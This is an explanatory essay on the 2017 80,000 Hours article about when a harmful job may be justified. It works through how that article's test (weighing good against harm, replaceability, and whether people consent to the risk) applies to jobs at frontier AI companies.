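# The 80,000 Hours "harmful job" article and the dispute over working at AI labs

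## What does the 2017 article say about taking a harmful job?

80,000 Hours is a British charity that studies careers and advises people who want to do good with theirs. According to its career guide, *80,000 Hours* (Todd, 2016), the charity began in Oxford in November 2011 and is named after the number of hours in a working life of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Benjamin Todd founded it with Will MacAskill, an Oxford moral philosopher who also helped start effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good they can.

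The charity became known early on for recommending "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job, often in finance, and giving much of the pay to effective charities. Todd's guide puts it first among four ways to help people through a career, ahead of advocacy, research and direct work. One objection is that some highly paid jobs do harm. MacAskill's early defence relied on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if you declined the job. If the bank will fill the post anyway, much of the harm happens either way, and the other candidate probably won't give the money away. A writer on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre suspected that this was why MacAskill did not treat the harms of Wall Street as a reason to work elsewhere. The same writer cited a Wall Street veteran's estimate that people in mortgage securitisation would have to donate more than they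 had ever made to undo their damage.

In June 2017 Todd and MacAskill set out a general answer in 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*. Their opening examples extend beyond banking and include someone who joins a factory farm to make conditions there less bad, and someone who works at a lab developing dangerous biotechnology to blow the whistle if something alarming happens.

People who worry about artificial intelligence face a similar choice. AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general AI systems (80,000 Hours now prefers the term "frontier AI company"). Capabilities work mainly makes AI systems more powerful or brings powerful systems sooner. Safety work aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and includes alignment research (getting systems to do what people intend), security against theft of the models, and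 risk policy. Someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe has reason to regard capabilities work as harmful, because it leaves less time to make the systems safe. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) judges that the great majority of jobs at these companies speed up progress, including sales and marketing jobs that merely help the company succeed. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against joining in every case, arguing that no lab is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment.

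### The default and the reasons for it

Todd and MacAskill reject "do no harm" as a rule for careers because every career causes some harm. Doctors make mistakes that kill patients. Even vegans eat grain, which is harvested in ways that kill field mice. A hermit in the woods might do almost no harm, but would also help nobody. So they look at how much harm a particular job does and how it comes about, and they warn against judging whole industries.

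By default, 80,000 Hours advises against any career that does significant harm directly, even when the person takes it "for the greater good." The article compares this to a standard case from moral philosophy, in which someone kills one person and uses the organs to save five. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong, even though four more people end up alive. The article gives five reasons for applying the same thinking to jobs.

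The most direct objection to taking a harmful job is that it might violate someone's rights. Most ethicists accept that violating rights can be justified when enough is at stake, such as killing one person to save 100,000, but only in exceptional circumstances. Few jobs involve killing anyone, but a seriously harmful one may still involve breaking other basic principles, such as telling the truth.

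Consequentialists, who hold that only outcomes ultimately matter, will not be persuaded by that argument, so Todd and MacAskill also point to hidden harms. A job that people think is harmful can damage your reputation and that of any movement you belong to, even if they're mistaken. Working among unethical people can wear down your character. Work that feels harmful from day to day is demotivating and may lead to burnout. Your career prospects may suffer, because industries with a bad name often shrink and because you meet fewer people who want to do good. Taking the job also makes it more acceptable for people who have no plan to do good with it to take it.

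The estimate of the benefits is probably too high as well. Someone who compares a dozen options using rough guesses and picks the one with the most impressive benefits is likely to pick one they overestimated. On closer inspection, the estimate will tend to fall back towards the average, an effect known as regression to the mean. Self-deception makes the overestimate worse, especially when the person stands to gain money, status or influence from the harmful choice. Todd and MacAskill add that people who did harm for a greater good have a terrible historical record.

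The article also argues from moral uncertainty. It cites a survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 25.9% favoured deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results), 18.2% favoured virtue ethics and the rest gave other answers. Someone who finds consequentialism convincing should therefore allow for some chance of being wrong, and avoid seriously harmful work if there are other ways to do a lot of good. There is also a practical reason to avoid such work, since people who find your job unethical won't want to work with you or support you later.

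Finally, people can often find a harmless job that is almost as good. Someone drawn to the deceptive marketing of financial products by the salary could go into venture capital instead, which also pays very well.

A careful estimate of a job's effects would weaken some of these reasons more than others. The appeal to rights would still apply. Hidden harms and over-optimism make an estimate wrong, but someone could at least try to correct for them. Whether better jobs are available depends on the job market and varies from person to person. Todd and MacAskill think the reasons together make a good case for mostly avoiding such jobs, which leaves room for exceptions.

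### The test

To find the exceptions, Todd and MacAskill separate jobs that do more harm than good, which everyone should refuse, from jobs that do more good than harm. Among the latter, some may still be wrong to take, and the test is meant to pick those out. It has three steps:

1. Compare the total benefits with the total harms, hidden harms included. If the benefits are not larger, don't take the job.
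2. Ask whether the benefits, compared with what would have happened otherwise, are about 100 times the harms, with high confidence. If they are, they plausibly outweigh moral objections of other kinds. Depending on your moral views, the threshold may be anywhere from 10 to 1,000.
3. If the benefits are between 1 and 100 times the harms, ask whether you would be harming people as a means to your end, whether the people made worse off do not consent, whether one group is exploited, and whether the arrangement is unjust. If the answer to any of these is yes, it's probably best to refuse, though it still depends on the situation.

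The figure of 100 is a rough estimate. Todd and MacAskill introduce it with the example of an axe murderer who comes to the door and asks where your family is. Lying is usually wrong, but nobody thinks it wrong here, because so much is at stake. They base their estimate of how much must be at stake in general on a "rough impression of the literature": many people settle around 100 times, people with more consequentialist views might accept 10, and people with more deontological views might want over 1,000. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a job and still disagree about whether enough is at stake to justify taking it.

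The article also warns that its thresholds assume the sizes of the benefits and harms are certain. Real estimates of the benefits are hugely uncertain, so it calls for significantly more caution.

Between 1 and 100, much depends on whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Harm is a means if the plan works through it, as when a terrorist kills civilians to promote a cause. It is a side effect if you foresee it but the plan doesn't need it, as when an army fighting a just war causes civilian deaths despite trying to avoid them. For side effects, Todd and MacAskill suggest that a much smaller margin may be enough, perhaps 2 to 5 times. They say this in the discussion before the steps, and it is hard to reconcile with the question about consent, since the victims of a side effect have seldom agreed to it.

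The debate about well-paid jobs already included a comparison with war. A 2013 post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center compared a lawyer who does corporate work in order to donate money with someone who orders a bombing raid, foreseeing civilian deaths but not intending them. The writer thought that even when the deaths are unintended, it does not seem right to cause 100 of them to save 101 other people. If the good has to be more than "slightly greater" than the harm, a factor of 2 to 5 is one way to specify how much greater.

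The article illustrates its remaining questions with everyday examples. A friend who loses money to you at poker agreed to play but not to be cheated, and a friend with a gambling addiction may not be able to give real consent at all. Many people call sweatshops exploitative, even though they may leave workers better off than they would otherwise be, because most of the gains go to the side with more power.

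Todd and MacAskill use Oskar Schindler's case as an example of an emergency in which serious harm may be justified. Schindler ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for the Nazis, and used the earnings to keep 1,200 Jewish workers safe. MacAskill had used the same example in June 2012, in 80,000 Hours' *Following in Schindler's footsteps*, to ask whether someone might work for an arms company supplying an unjust war, given that a more ruthless person would otherwise take the job.

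Schindler also deliberately ran the munitions factory inefficiently so that it produced less ammunition. Because he did the harmful part of his job badly, his example gives much less support to someone who does the harmful part well and makes up for it elsewhere.

### The finance example

Todd and MacAskill estimate how much good someone could do by taking a finance job that pays $200,000 a year and donating $50,000 of it. They count the good done by giving $1 to a random American as one unit. People who receive cash from the charity GiveDirectly are about 100 times poorer, and money does more good for people who have less of it. Todd and MacAskill conservatively count a dollar given to GiveDirectly as only 20 units. They estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, is about four times as effective, so a dollar given to it is worth 80 units. By this estimate,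 donating $50,000 a year to the foundation does as much good as giving $4 million to random Americans, and saves about seven lives a year.

For the harms, Todd and MacAskill cite a rough estimate that finance workers cost the American economy about 30% of their salary, which they put at about $70,000 a year. Dividing the $4 million benefit by $70,000 gives a ratio of about 57. However, 30% of a $200,000 salary is $60,000, which would make the ratio about 67. Todd and MacAskill say only that the benefits are more than 50 times the harms, which is true with either figure. They also estimate a harm of $42,000 a year for jobs that raise the chance of a financial crisis. With any of these three figures, the benefits are less than 100 times the harms.

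| Assumptions | Yearly good | Yearly harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of about $70,000 | $4 million | $70,000 | 57 |
| Harm of exactly 30% of $200,000 | $4 million | $60,000 | 67 |
| Todd and MacAskill's own estimate for jobs that raise crisis risk | $4 million | $42,000 | 95 |
| As in the first row, but with 100 units per dollar to GiveDirectly instead of 20 | $20 million | $70,000 | 286 |

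The result in the last row depends heavily on one cautious assumption, the reduction from 100 units to 20. Without it, the same job easily passes the second step. The job would also pass with a larger donation. At 80 units per dollar and $70,000 of harm, donating $87,500 brings the ratio to exactly 100. This suggests that the second step is poorly suited to close calls and is best kept for cases where the good far exceeds the harm on any reasonable assumptions.

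Since the job falls short of 100, they go on to the third step, where the answer depends on what the work involves. Selling people mortgages they can't afford while hiding the risk is deception, so it is impermissible however much the seller donates. A hedge fund that profits at other investors' expense is more like the poker game, because most of the losers are wealthy people who understand and accept the risks. An asset manager who never beats the market wastes clients' money, but Todd and MacAskill think it is permissible to take the fee and donate it if nobody is deceived.

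Some jobs are also much more harmful than the average. Todd and MacAskill think it plausible that certain bank executives did more harm before the 2008 crisis than donating their whole income could have undone, which is close to the Wall Street veteran's complaint. A permissible job can still be a poor choice, and they suggest that someone suited to finance might do better to start a technology company or work directly for an organisation that needs their skills more than it needs money.

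The article acknowledges that its calculation leaves out hidden harms, though its first step calls for including them. It offers a guess that the example set to others is good on balance, because finance jobs are common and large donations are not. It presents reputation as a greater concern, since the link between effective altruism and finance had put some people off the movement, but says this will probably matter little in future, "since those costs have already been paid."

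### What changed after 2017

Later events undermined that expectation. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and US prosecutors soon charged its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud. 80,000 Hours had held up Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give. Rob Wiblin, the host of its podcast, linked to the harmful-job article in the notes to an episode on the collapse. 80,000 Hours dates a revised version of the article to March 2023. In explaining how FTX had changed its advice, it listed the article among those it had altered most and said it had expanded the reasons against harmful careers (80,000 Hours, 2023). Todd included the article as an appendix to *The 80,000 Hours Career Guide* (2023). The article still contains the line about costs already paid.

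The article has changed somewhat since 2017. The finance example appears to be original, since it rests on a 2016 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Philosophy Talk's *Harmful Jobs, Net Impact*, a summary written while Scott Pruitt ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (he left in July 2018), already mentions rights, hidden harms and the conclusion that people probably shouldn't take such jobs. It is less clear how fully the first version made the other points. An early summary reposted by Giving Compass, a site for donors, includes the warning against harmful careers but not the sentence that now follows it, which warns against doing things within a job that seem very wrong by common sense. That sentence fits 80,000 Hours' account of what it wanted to stress after FTX collapsed. The mention of the charges against Bankman-Fried must also date from after the collapse.

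80,000 Hours has also narrowed its definition of earning to give. In its article *Earning to give*, the term now covers only jobs that the person believes to be morally neutral or positive, so it no longer includes knowingly doing harm and offsetting it with donations.

### Where AI comes in

Todd and MacAskill list kinds of work that probably do more harm than donations can make up for, including weapons development, factory farming, fraudulent medicine, marketing for tobacco and gambling, and activities that make financial firms highly risky. They call the list guesswork and say that any entry could easily be wrong. The list does not include AI. For AI labs, 80,000 Hours links to its separate review, which first appeared in June 2023, so the link must have been added after both the original article and the March revision.

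Two other passages are more relevant to someone with a job offer from an AI lab. One discusses joining a harmful industry to improve it, for instance by working on a factory farm for a year to publicise the conditions. Todd and MacAskill advise caution and getting an outside opinion, but think taking such a job could be justified if the expected benefits were something like 100 times the harms. They find it more acceptable if the job does not involve harming the animals directly, because the harm then looks more like a side effect.

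The other passage is about careers in national security, and its wording doesn't show whether it dates from 2017. The US security establishment has a large influence on how AI develops, and the charity regards AI risk as one of the world's most pressing problems. It suggests that for someone who makes enough progress on that risk, the benefits may well outweigh even serious harm, provided no better option exists. It also reminds readers how much harm people have done in the name of national security. This is the only place in the article where the charity applies the outweighing argument to AI, and the employer it has in mind is a government.

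## Does a job at an AI lab do more good than harm?

The first step of the test is to add up the good and the harm a job does, and refuse the job if the harm is larger. In the finance example, Todd and MacAskill could estimate both in dollars. For a job at an AI lab, both are mostly changes in the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure.

80,000 Hours tried to weigh the two sides in its review of lab jobs, which it published in June 2023 and rewrote in August 2024. It said that events since the first version had made it more concerned about people working for these companies. In September 2026 the page still listed August 2024 as the date of its last substantial update. Later edits are small, such as a line that extends the account of OpenAI's dispute over nonprofit control into 2025.

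The 2023 version cited the harmful-job article directly. In that version, 80,000 Hours called broadly advancing AI capabilities "probably harmful" and said it was "really unclear" how such jobs fit the article's framework, but guessed that it should sometimes recommend them anyway. Neither version works through the steps of the test for a lab job.

### What goes on each side

The main harm is that work at a lab speeds up AI development, which leaves less time to make AI safe. People who work at a lab may also directly help build a system that causes a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours finds the argument about time "very powerful". This argument applies even to sales staff, because sales and investment pay for the next model. Other labs may also speed up, either to keep pace or because they learn from leaked and published results. But labs compete for the same chips, engineers and investors, so some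 of one lab's gains come at the expense of others.

It isn't certain that developing advanced AI sooner is worse. The world's stock of computing power grows whether or not AI research advances, so if researchers slow down now, they may later have so much unused hardware (a "hardware overhang") that the final stage of development goes dangerously fast. And if one lab is more careful than the rest, its lead might keep reckless competitors out. 80,000 Hours takes both points seriously but still thinks it "pretty reasonable" to avoid work that mainly speeds up AI development. The second point also depends on there being a more careful lab, and the charity expects commercial pressure to push all labs towards similar behaviour.

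On the other side, safety researchers at a lab get stronger models, more computing power and often better collaborators than they would elsewhere. Security staff can stop thieves from copying the models. Policy staff can write the rules for testing and releasing them, and other labs may follow. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy" of 2023 influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create their own. Any employee can also object to a bad decision, blow the whistle or resign, although the charity doesn't think the hope of changing a company should be a big reason to join it. For someone early in their career, the largest benefit may be career capital, since a junior employee's direct effect is small, whether good or bad.

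Some people use that career capital after they leave. 80,000 Hours' 2026 page *What should you do next?* tells lab staff they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples include Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. The charity picked them because they had become influential, so they are a poor guide to what the average hire will achieve.

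Critics think these benefits are much smaller than they look. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that one more researcher probably won't improve the odds much, and that a lab may forbid its staff to take important alignment insights elsewhere. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety. He left to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Even if he is right about competition, it doesn't follow that his old job did more harm than good, since work outside the labs may simply do more good.

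The first step also includes hidden harms, and lab jobs have several. Pay that rewards people for staying makes it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it. Governments and independent evaluators may distrust a former employee who still owns shares. People can also come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do, which is called value drift. All of these reduce the good someone can do later with their career capital.

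### Safety roles and the "vast majority"

80,000 Hours thinks the answer depends on the job. It thinks some roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk are among the highest-impact jobs anywhere for people who suit them. These include alignment research, information security, some governance research, and work on the company's own safety policies. It thinks the "vast majority" of lab jobs mainly speed up AI progress. This group covers research on more powerful models as well as product, design, communications, fundraising, HR and operations. It advises people to avoid such jobs unless they trust the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

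In 2023 the warning was much narrower. 80,000 Hours applied it to technical work such as making large models more efficient to train, and was wary of marketing, commercialisation and fundraising. It thought many roles advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might help. By 2024 it had extended the warning to ordinary support jobs.

The division is useful, but you can't tell from a job title which side someone's work falls on. One alignment technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It has helped developers control their models but also made the models more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says people disagree strongly about which research does. Capabilities work also varies in how much it speeds up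 the field. In 2024 the charity thought that training larger models did so most, and that fine-tuning finished models and building applications did so less.

The employer matters more for some roles than for others. The charity guesses that securing powerful systems is good at any lab, but that communications work is good only at a responsible one. Safety research falls in between, because it needs the company's support. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, but the team reportedly didn't get it. Several senior members left in spring 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Someone who joined expecting those resources would have overestimated how much good they could do there, through no fault of their own.

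### Eleven anonymous answers

Before publishing the first review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. *Anonymous advice* prints the 11 replies. They are now dated, and one respondent appears to write about GPT-4 as a model OpenAI had yet to release. They also don't show how common each view was, because the charity chose people it knew disagreed and half of them didn't answer. None of the 11 respondents applies the 2017 test, but they disagree about the quantities it requires.

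Expert 3 thinks that, because capabilities are ahead of alignment, capabilities work mainly hastens "the destruction of everything", and that this far outweighs benefits such as influence over colleagues. Expert 3 argues that some safety problems take years of sequential work. In Expert 3's example, a problem takes 20 years to solve without advanced AI to study and 10 years with it, and the world survives for only five years after the AI arrives. Those five years are enough to solve half of the problem, but the other half takes ten years of work beforehand. If the AI would have arrived in ten years and capabilities researchers bring it forward to nine, the problem doesn't get solved in time.

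Expert 8 thinks one person makes little difference to the speed of AI. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would be an increase of 1/6,000. Expert 8 weighs this against the chance that a safety-minded person brings back ideas from other fields, leads a new area of safety research or shapes how a lab makes decisions. Expert 10 also thinks that adding one engineer or researcher usually has a small effect that is easy to outweigh.

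Expert 9 thinks such averages are misleading because a few top researchers and engineers account for a large part of all progress. In this expert's view, a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both speeds up alignment and avoids speeding up AI. Expert 9 would judge the team rather than the company, since some labs with a bad reputation have good alignment teams and some labs that talk a lot about safety have large teams accelerating capabilities.

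Expert 11 cares most about whether the leading labs can trust one another enough to agree on rules. In Expert 11's view, capabilities work could be justified if the worker, without deception, made one lab 1% less inclined to think a rival would betray it after getting transformative AI first. A gain of 0.1% might be too small, and 10% would be more than enough. A threshold is helpful, but it's hard to see how an employee could tell a 1% gain from a 0.1% gain, or from nothing. Expert 11 partly concedes this by advising people who can't judge such relationships to stay out of capabilities research.

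### A worked example

Some of these disagreements are easier to see with numbers. The harm from speeding up AI is roughly the number of years sooner it arrives, multiplied by the risk each of those years adds. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

If 6,000 people contribute equally to AI progress, one more person working for a year brings powerful AI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half. If each year of speedup adds 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, that person adds about 0.00017 percentage points. If the worker is instead ten times as influential, as Expert 9 might expect of a very talented one, and each year of speedup adds 5 percentage points, the worker adds about 0.008 percentage points.

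| | Average worker, haste costs 1 point a year | Influential worker, haste costs 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time brought forward | 1/6,000 of a year | 1/600 of a year |
| Added risk | 0.00017 points | 0.0083 points |
| Cut in risk needed to break even | 0.00017 points | 0.0083 points |
| Cut in risk needed for a 100-fold benefit | 0.017 points | 0.83 points |

To pass the first step, a worker only has to do more good than harm. The last row shows what it would take to meet the article's usual threshold for outweighing other moral objections. In the second column, one person would have to reduce catastrophe risk by nearly one percentage point for each year of work, which is an enormous amount for almost anyone.

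Even an added risk of 0.00017 percentage points would mean about 13,000 deaths on average if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive. So we can't conclude from Expert 8's fraction alone that the harm is negligible. It has to be compared with the benefit of one person's work.

Suppose 1,000 safety researchers working for a year would together cut the risk by 1 point, or 0.001 points each on average. If each also sped up AI as much as the average worker in the first column, they would do six times as much good as harm. With the figures in the second column, they would do about eight times as much harm as good. Whether a safety job passes the first step therefore depends on two numbers that nobody knows. But safety researchers probably speed up AI less than their colleagues who work on capabilities, which is the best reason for treating their jobs differently.

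Expert 8 could reasonably answer that safety is a much smaller field, so one newcomer counts for more. One person adds 20 times as large a share to a field of 300 people as to a field of 6,000. But this argument applies best to people who do safety work or move to it soon afterwards.

### Is 1/6,000 still a sensible figure in 2026?

The 1/6,000 figure was always a rough estimate, because most people who publish at a machine learning conference have never worked on training the largest models. People who do that work at a lab each have a much larger share of it than 1/6,000. AI systems also now do much of the labs' research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025.

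Writing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean doing eight times as much research. METR (2026) treats the two as separate quantities because researchers also do other work and change how they spend their time when coding gets faster. In the simplest version of its model, a researcher's overall gain is 8 raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding were a third of the work, for example, the researcher would get twice as much done. METR finds that the result depends little on how easily coding can replace other work, because 8 happens to be close to e² (about 7.4).

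But a gain that everyone shares doesn't change one person's share of the total. If AI doubles the output of 6,000 people, each still contributes 1/6,000 of it. The number of people the work depends on matters more, as does how much extra labour speeds it up when computing power is also scarce. Anthropic estimates that doubling overall progress by raising productivity would need about ten times the gain it observes. Redwood Research's response, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model), takes this to mean making labour about 40 times faster and guesses that 5 times would be enough to double progress.

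These two figures allow a rough update of Expert 8's estimate. If progress grows as a fixed power of labour, 1% more labour means about 0.2% more progress on Anthropic's figure and 0.4% on Redwood's. Suppose, again only for illustration, that frontier training depends on 600 people. One more would bring AI forward by between 1/3,200 and 1/1,400 of a year for each year worked, about two to four times Expert 8's figure. This may be too high, because both estimates concern making existing workers faster, which usually helps more than hiring new ones.

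1/6,000 looks too low for someone who works on frontier training, though perhaps not by a factor of ten. The other half of the calculation may have changed more. Expert 8 assumed that speeding up AI "today" would do little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being better prepared nearer the critical period. That was easier to assume before GPT-4. Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any human may arrive within the next couple of years, which would mean the critical period is near.

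### Would someone else do the job anyway?

Many people considering a lab job suspect that their choice doesn't matter, because the lab will hire someone else if they decline. MacAskill (2014) set out this reasoning in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. If a doctor saves ten lives a week and the next candidate would have saved nine, the doctor makes a difference of one life a week. MacAskill applied the same subtraction to harm. If a petrochemical company would otherwise hire an engineer who emits as much carbon dioxide, taking the job makes nobody worse off, and donating the salary helps some people.

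This is the right way to estimate a person's effect, and the 2017 test itself refers to "counterfactual" benefits. But 80,000 Hours soon thought people were relying on it too much. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd pointed out that if a person's true effect is half of what it appears to be, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm." The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, or may have to hire someone much worse. The candidate who misses out will take another job, which will have its own effects. Todd apologised for the charity's early, "misleadingly simple" presentation of the idea.

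Replaceability improves a job's benefit-to-harm ratio only if the substitute would do a smaller share of the good than of the harm. Suppose a job does 10 units of good and 2 of harm, a ratio of 5. If a substitute would do 90% of both, the person who takes the job adds 1 unit of good and 0.2 of harm, and the ratio is still 5. If the substitute would do 90% of the harm but only half of the good, the person adds 5 units of good and 0.2 of harm, and the ratio rises to 25. If the substitute would do 90% of the good but only half of the harm, the person adds 1 unit of each, and the ratio falls to 1.

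This is why the argument worked fairly well for bankers who donate. A lab employee who plans to do good through the work itself needs a different reason to think a replacement would do less good.

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues against turning down alignment jobs at AI labs. He doesn't cite the 2017 article, but his argument has the form it needs. He is responding to people who think "prosaic" alignment, which works on making current kinds of AI system behave, mainly helps labs release products sooner. He considers the debate over this highly relevant to independent researchers choosing what to work on, but "completely misguided" as an argument for turning down an alignment job at a lab. He argues that the lab would instead hire someone equally talented who doesn't care about existential risk. That person would speed up the lab just as much, but would work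 on releasing the current model rather than on research that might help with much more powerful ones.

If Halberstadt is right about the substitute, the job does little extra harm and some extra good, so it passes the first step easily. But much the same argument would justify capabilities work. Halberstadt raises this problem in a footnote and admits he has no clear-cut answer. He thinks frontier research is "obviously bad" while prosaic alignment is a borderline case, and that this difference is enough to justify treating them differently. But if a substitute would do all the same harm, how bad the work is shouldn't affect the calculation. The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* similarly objected that MacAskill's argument by itself set no limit on the jobs it could justify.

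A commenter called RationalElf argued that if someone just as good will fill the alignment post, as Halberstadt assumes, then people who care about existential risk are free to work elsewhere. They could perhaps go to METR, where only someone who shares their concern is likely to take the job. But RationalElf doesn't accept the assumption, and thinks that labs sometimes leave alignment roles empty or fill them with noticeably weaker people. Halberstadt replied that this matters only to someone who would be much better than the other candidates, which he thinks is unlikely because the labs pay so well. He added that his advice is for people who would otherwise work outside AI safety, such as ordinary software engineers, and that anyone with a better safety job should keep it.

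80,000 Hours sides with RationalElf on the facts. It argues in its review that a job offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the next person on the list, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the labs are short of talent. It adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. If 80,000 Hours is right about hiring, a good alignment researcher adds more safety work than Halberstadt's argument allows. A good capabilities researcher also does more harm, because the lab would have made slower progress with the person it would have hired instead.

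## If the good outweighs the harm, can the job still be wrong?

A job can do more good than harm and still resemble killing one person to give their organs to five others. The second half of the test is whether it does. For a job at an AI lab, this depends on whether the plan relies on speeding up AI and whether the people who would bear the risk have agreed to it.

### Does the plan need faster AI?

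One way to tell a means from a side effect is to imagine that the harm never happens and ask whether the plan would still work. An alignment researcher's plan would still work if the research made models safer without making them more useful or profitable. The same is true of a security engineer's plan to protect a model from theft, so speeding up AI is a side effect of both jobs.

The answer is less clear for a pretraining engineer, who works on the long first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Suppose the engineer wants two years of experience to use in safety work later. The engineer could say that the plan needs only the skills, and that the stronger model is a by-product. But the engineer gets those skills by making models stronger, and earns promotion and a good reputation by succeeding at it. If every experiment failed, much of the career capital would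 be lost too. Unlike a terrorist's plan, this one doesn't need anyone to be in danger, but it does depend on the harmful work going well, which makes that work close to a means.

The salesperson who donates is most like the corporate lawyer in *Doing Harm Through Law?*, MacAskill's 2013 Petrie-Flom Center post. He argues that the lawyer doesn't intend the harm, because she would switch to a harmless job if it paid as well. Many salespeople at a lab could say the same. The argument is less convincing if much of their pay is in shares, because then their donations grow with the company's success.

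MacAskill also distinguishes two kinds of side effect. A lawyer who does less harm than her replacement would is like someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, because she reduces harm that would have happened anyway. Only a lawyer who does at least as much harm as her replacement is like the person who orders the bombing raid, and her job is justified only if its benefit is well above the harm. An alignment researcher who takes the place of someone careless about catastrophe could be in the trolley case. A talented pretraining engineer or salesperson is in the bombing case, since the lab would progress more slowly or sell less without them.

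| Job | Is speeding up AI a means or a side effect? | Who bears the risk, and who gains? | Did they consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | Side effect | Everyone bears it, and everyone gains if the research works | No |
| Security engineer | Side effect, probably a small one | Everyone bears it, and everyone gains if thieves fail | No |
| Pretraining engineer who wants skills for safety work | Close to a means | Everyone bears it now, and gains later if the engineer does switch | No |
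| Salesperson who donates | Side effect, less clearly so if paid in shares | Everyone bears it, and the gains go to whoever the donations help | No |

Lab staff and investors have accepted the risk for themselves, but they are a tiny fraction of the people exposed to it. They also collect most of the profit, which matters for the test's questions about exploitation and injustice. The salesperson adds directly to that imbalance, while the safety staff add less, though the same profits help pay their salaries.

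### Two answers about consent

The checklist gives the same advice about all four jobs because the public hasn't consented. It's "probably best not to do it" unless the good is about 100 times the harm. But Todd and MacAskill also say that 2 to 5 times may be enough when the harm is a side effect.

This matters for the people 80,000 Hours most wants to see at labs. In the first version of the worked example, the average safety researcher did about six times as much good as harm. That is enough to satisfy the remark about side effects, but far below the checklist's threshold of 100 times. A security engineer who did the same amount of good but sped up AI only a tenth as much would do about 60 times as much good as harm, which is still below that threshold.

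The two passages combine the same considerations differently. In the discussion, the required ratio falls if the harm is a side effect or if the people affected consent, while in the checklist a single bad answer counts against the job. Taken literally, the checklist would rule out a lot of ordinary work. For example, a delivery driver puts pedestrians at risk without their consent, and nobody checks whether the deliveries do 100 times as much good as harm.

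In their conclusion, Todd and MacAskill reserve the lower ratio for harms that "aren't especially morally problematic", such as those done by an overpaid asset manager. Wasting investors' money is much less serious than risking their lives, so on this reading the safety researcher needs a ratio well above 5. Yet their main example of a side effect is the death of civilians in a just war, which is about as serious as a harm can be. The most sensible reading is probably that a lack of consent raises the required ratio, and raises it further when the harm is grave, though not always to 100.

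Some conduct is wrong even when the good outweighs the harm. 80,000 Hours rules out withholding important negative information to make a better pitch for a charity or an idea, and covering up unethical behaviour by someone who does important work. By the same standard, a salesperson shouldn't hide a model's known dangers from a customer, and a safety researcher shouldn't keep quiet about a colleague's misconduct to protect the lab's safety programme.

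### How good is the organ analogy?

In the organ case, one person certainly dies and five others benefit. An alignment researcher adds a tiny risk for everyone and, if the work succeeds, removes a larger one for the same people, so nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. With the first set of figures in the worked example, haste raises each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.00017 percentage points and the research lowers it by 0.001, a net reduction of about 1 in 120,000.

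This is a strong defence of safety jobs, but it doesn't cover every job in the table. If the salesperson's donations pay for mosquito nets, most of the people who bear the extra risk get nothing in return.

Critics can reply that nobody asked for the public's consent. We forgive a doctor's mistake partly because the patient agreed to be treated, knowing that the treatment might go wrong. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the operation improves the patient's odds.

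It isn't possible to get consent from everyone in the world, so some writers ask what the public would say if it understood the risk. *Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes avoiding work that is illegal or "would be illegal if the public knew what you were really doing". The post predicts that the public would ban creating very powerful AI systems if most people understood the costs and benefits. It doesn't draw on the 2017 article, which a commenter recommended as the best treatment of the subject and considered more restrictive than the post.

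In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread critical of Anthropic on the forum LessWrong, one participant guesses that people would riot worldwide if they learned what the labs are doing. Another asks why people didn't riot worldwide against the creators of nuclear weapons, which in this participant's view carried a single-digit percentage risk of killing everyone. Both are guessing what people would accept, which is a weak substitute for their actual consent. A third suggests that a company could come closer to asking for consent by explaining loudly in public what it is doing. A company's leaders can do this more easily than a new security engineer can.

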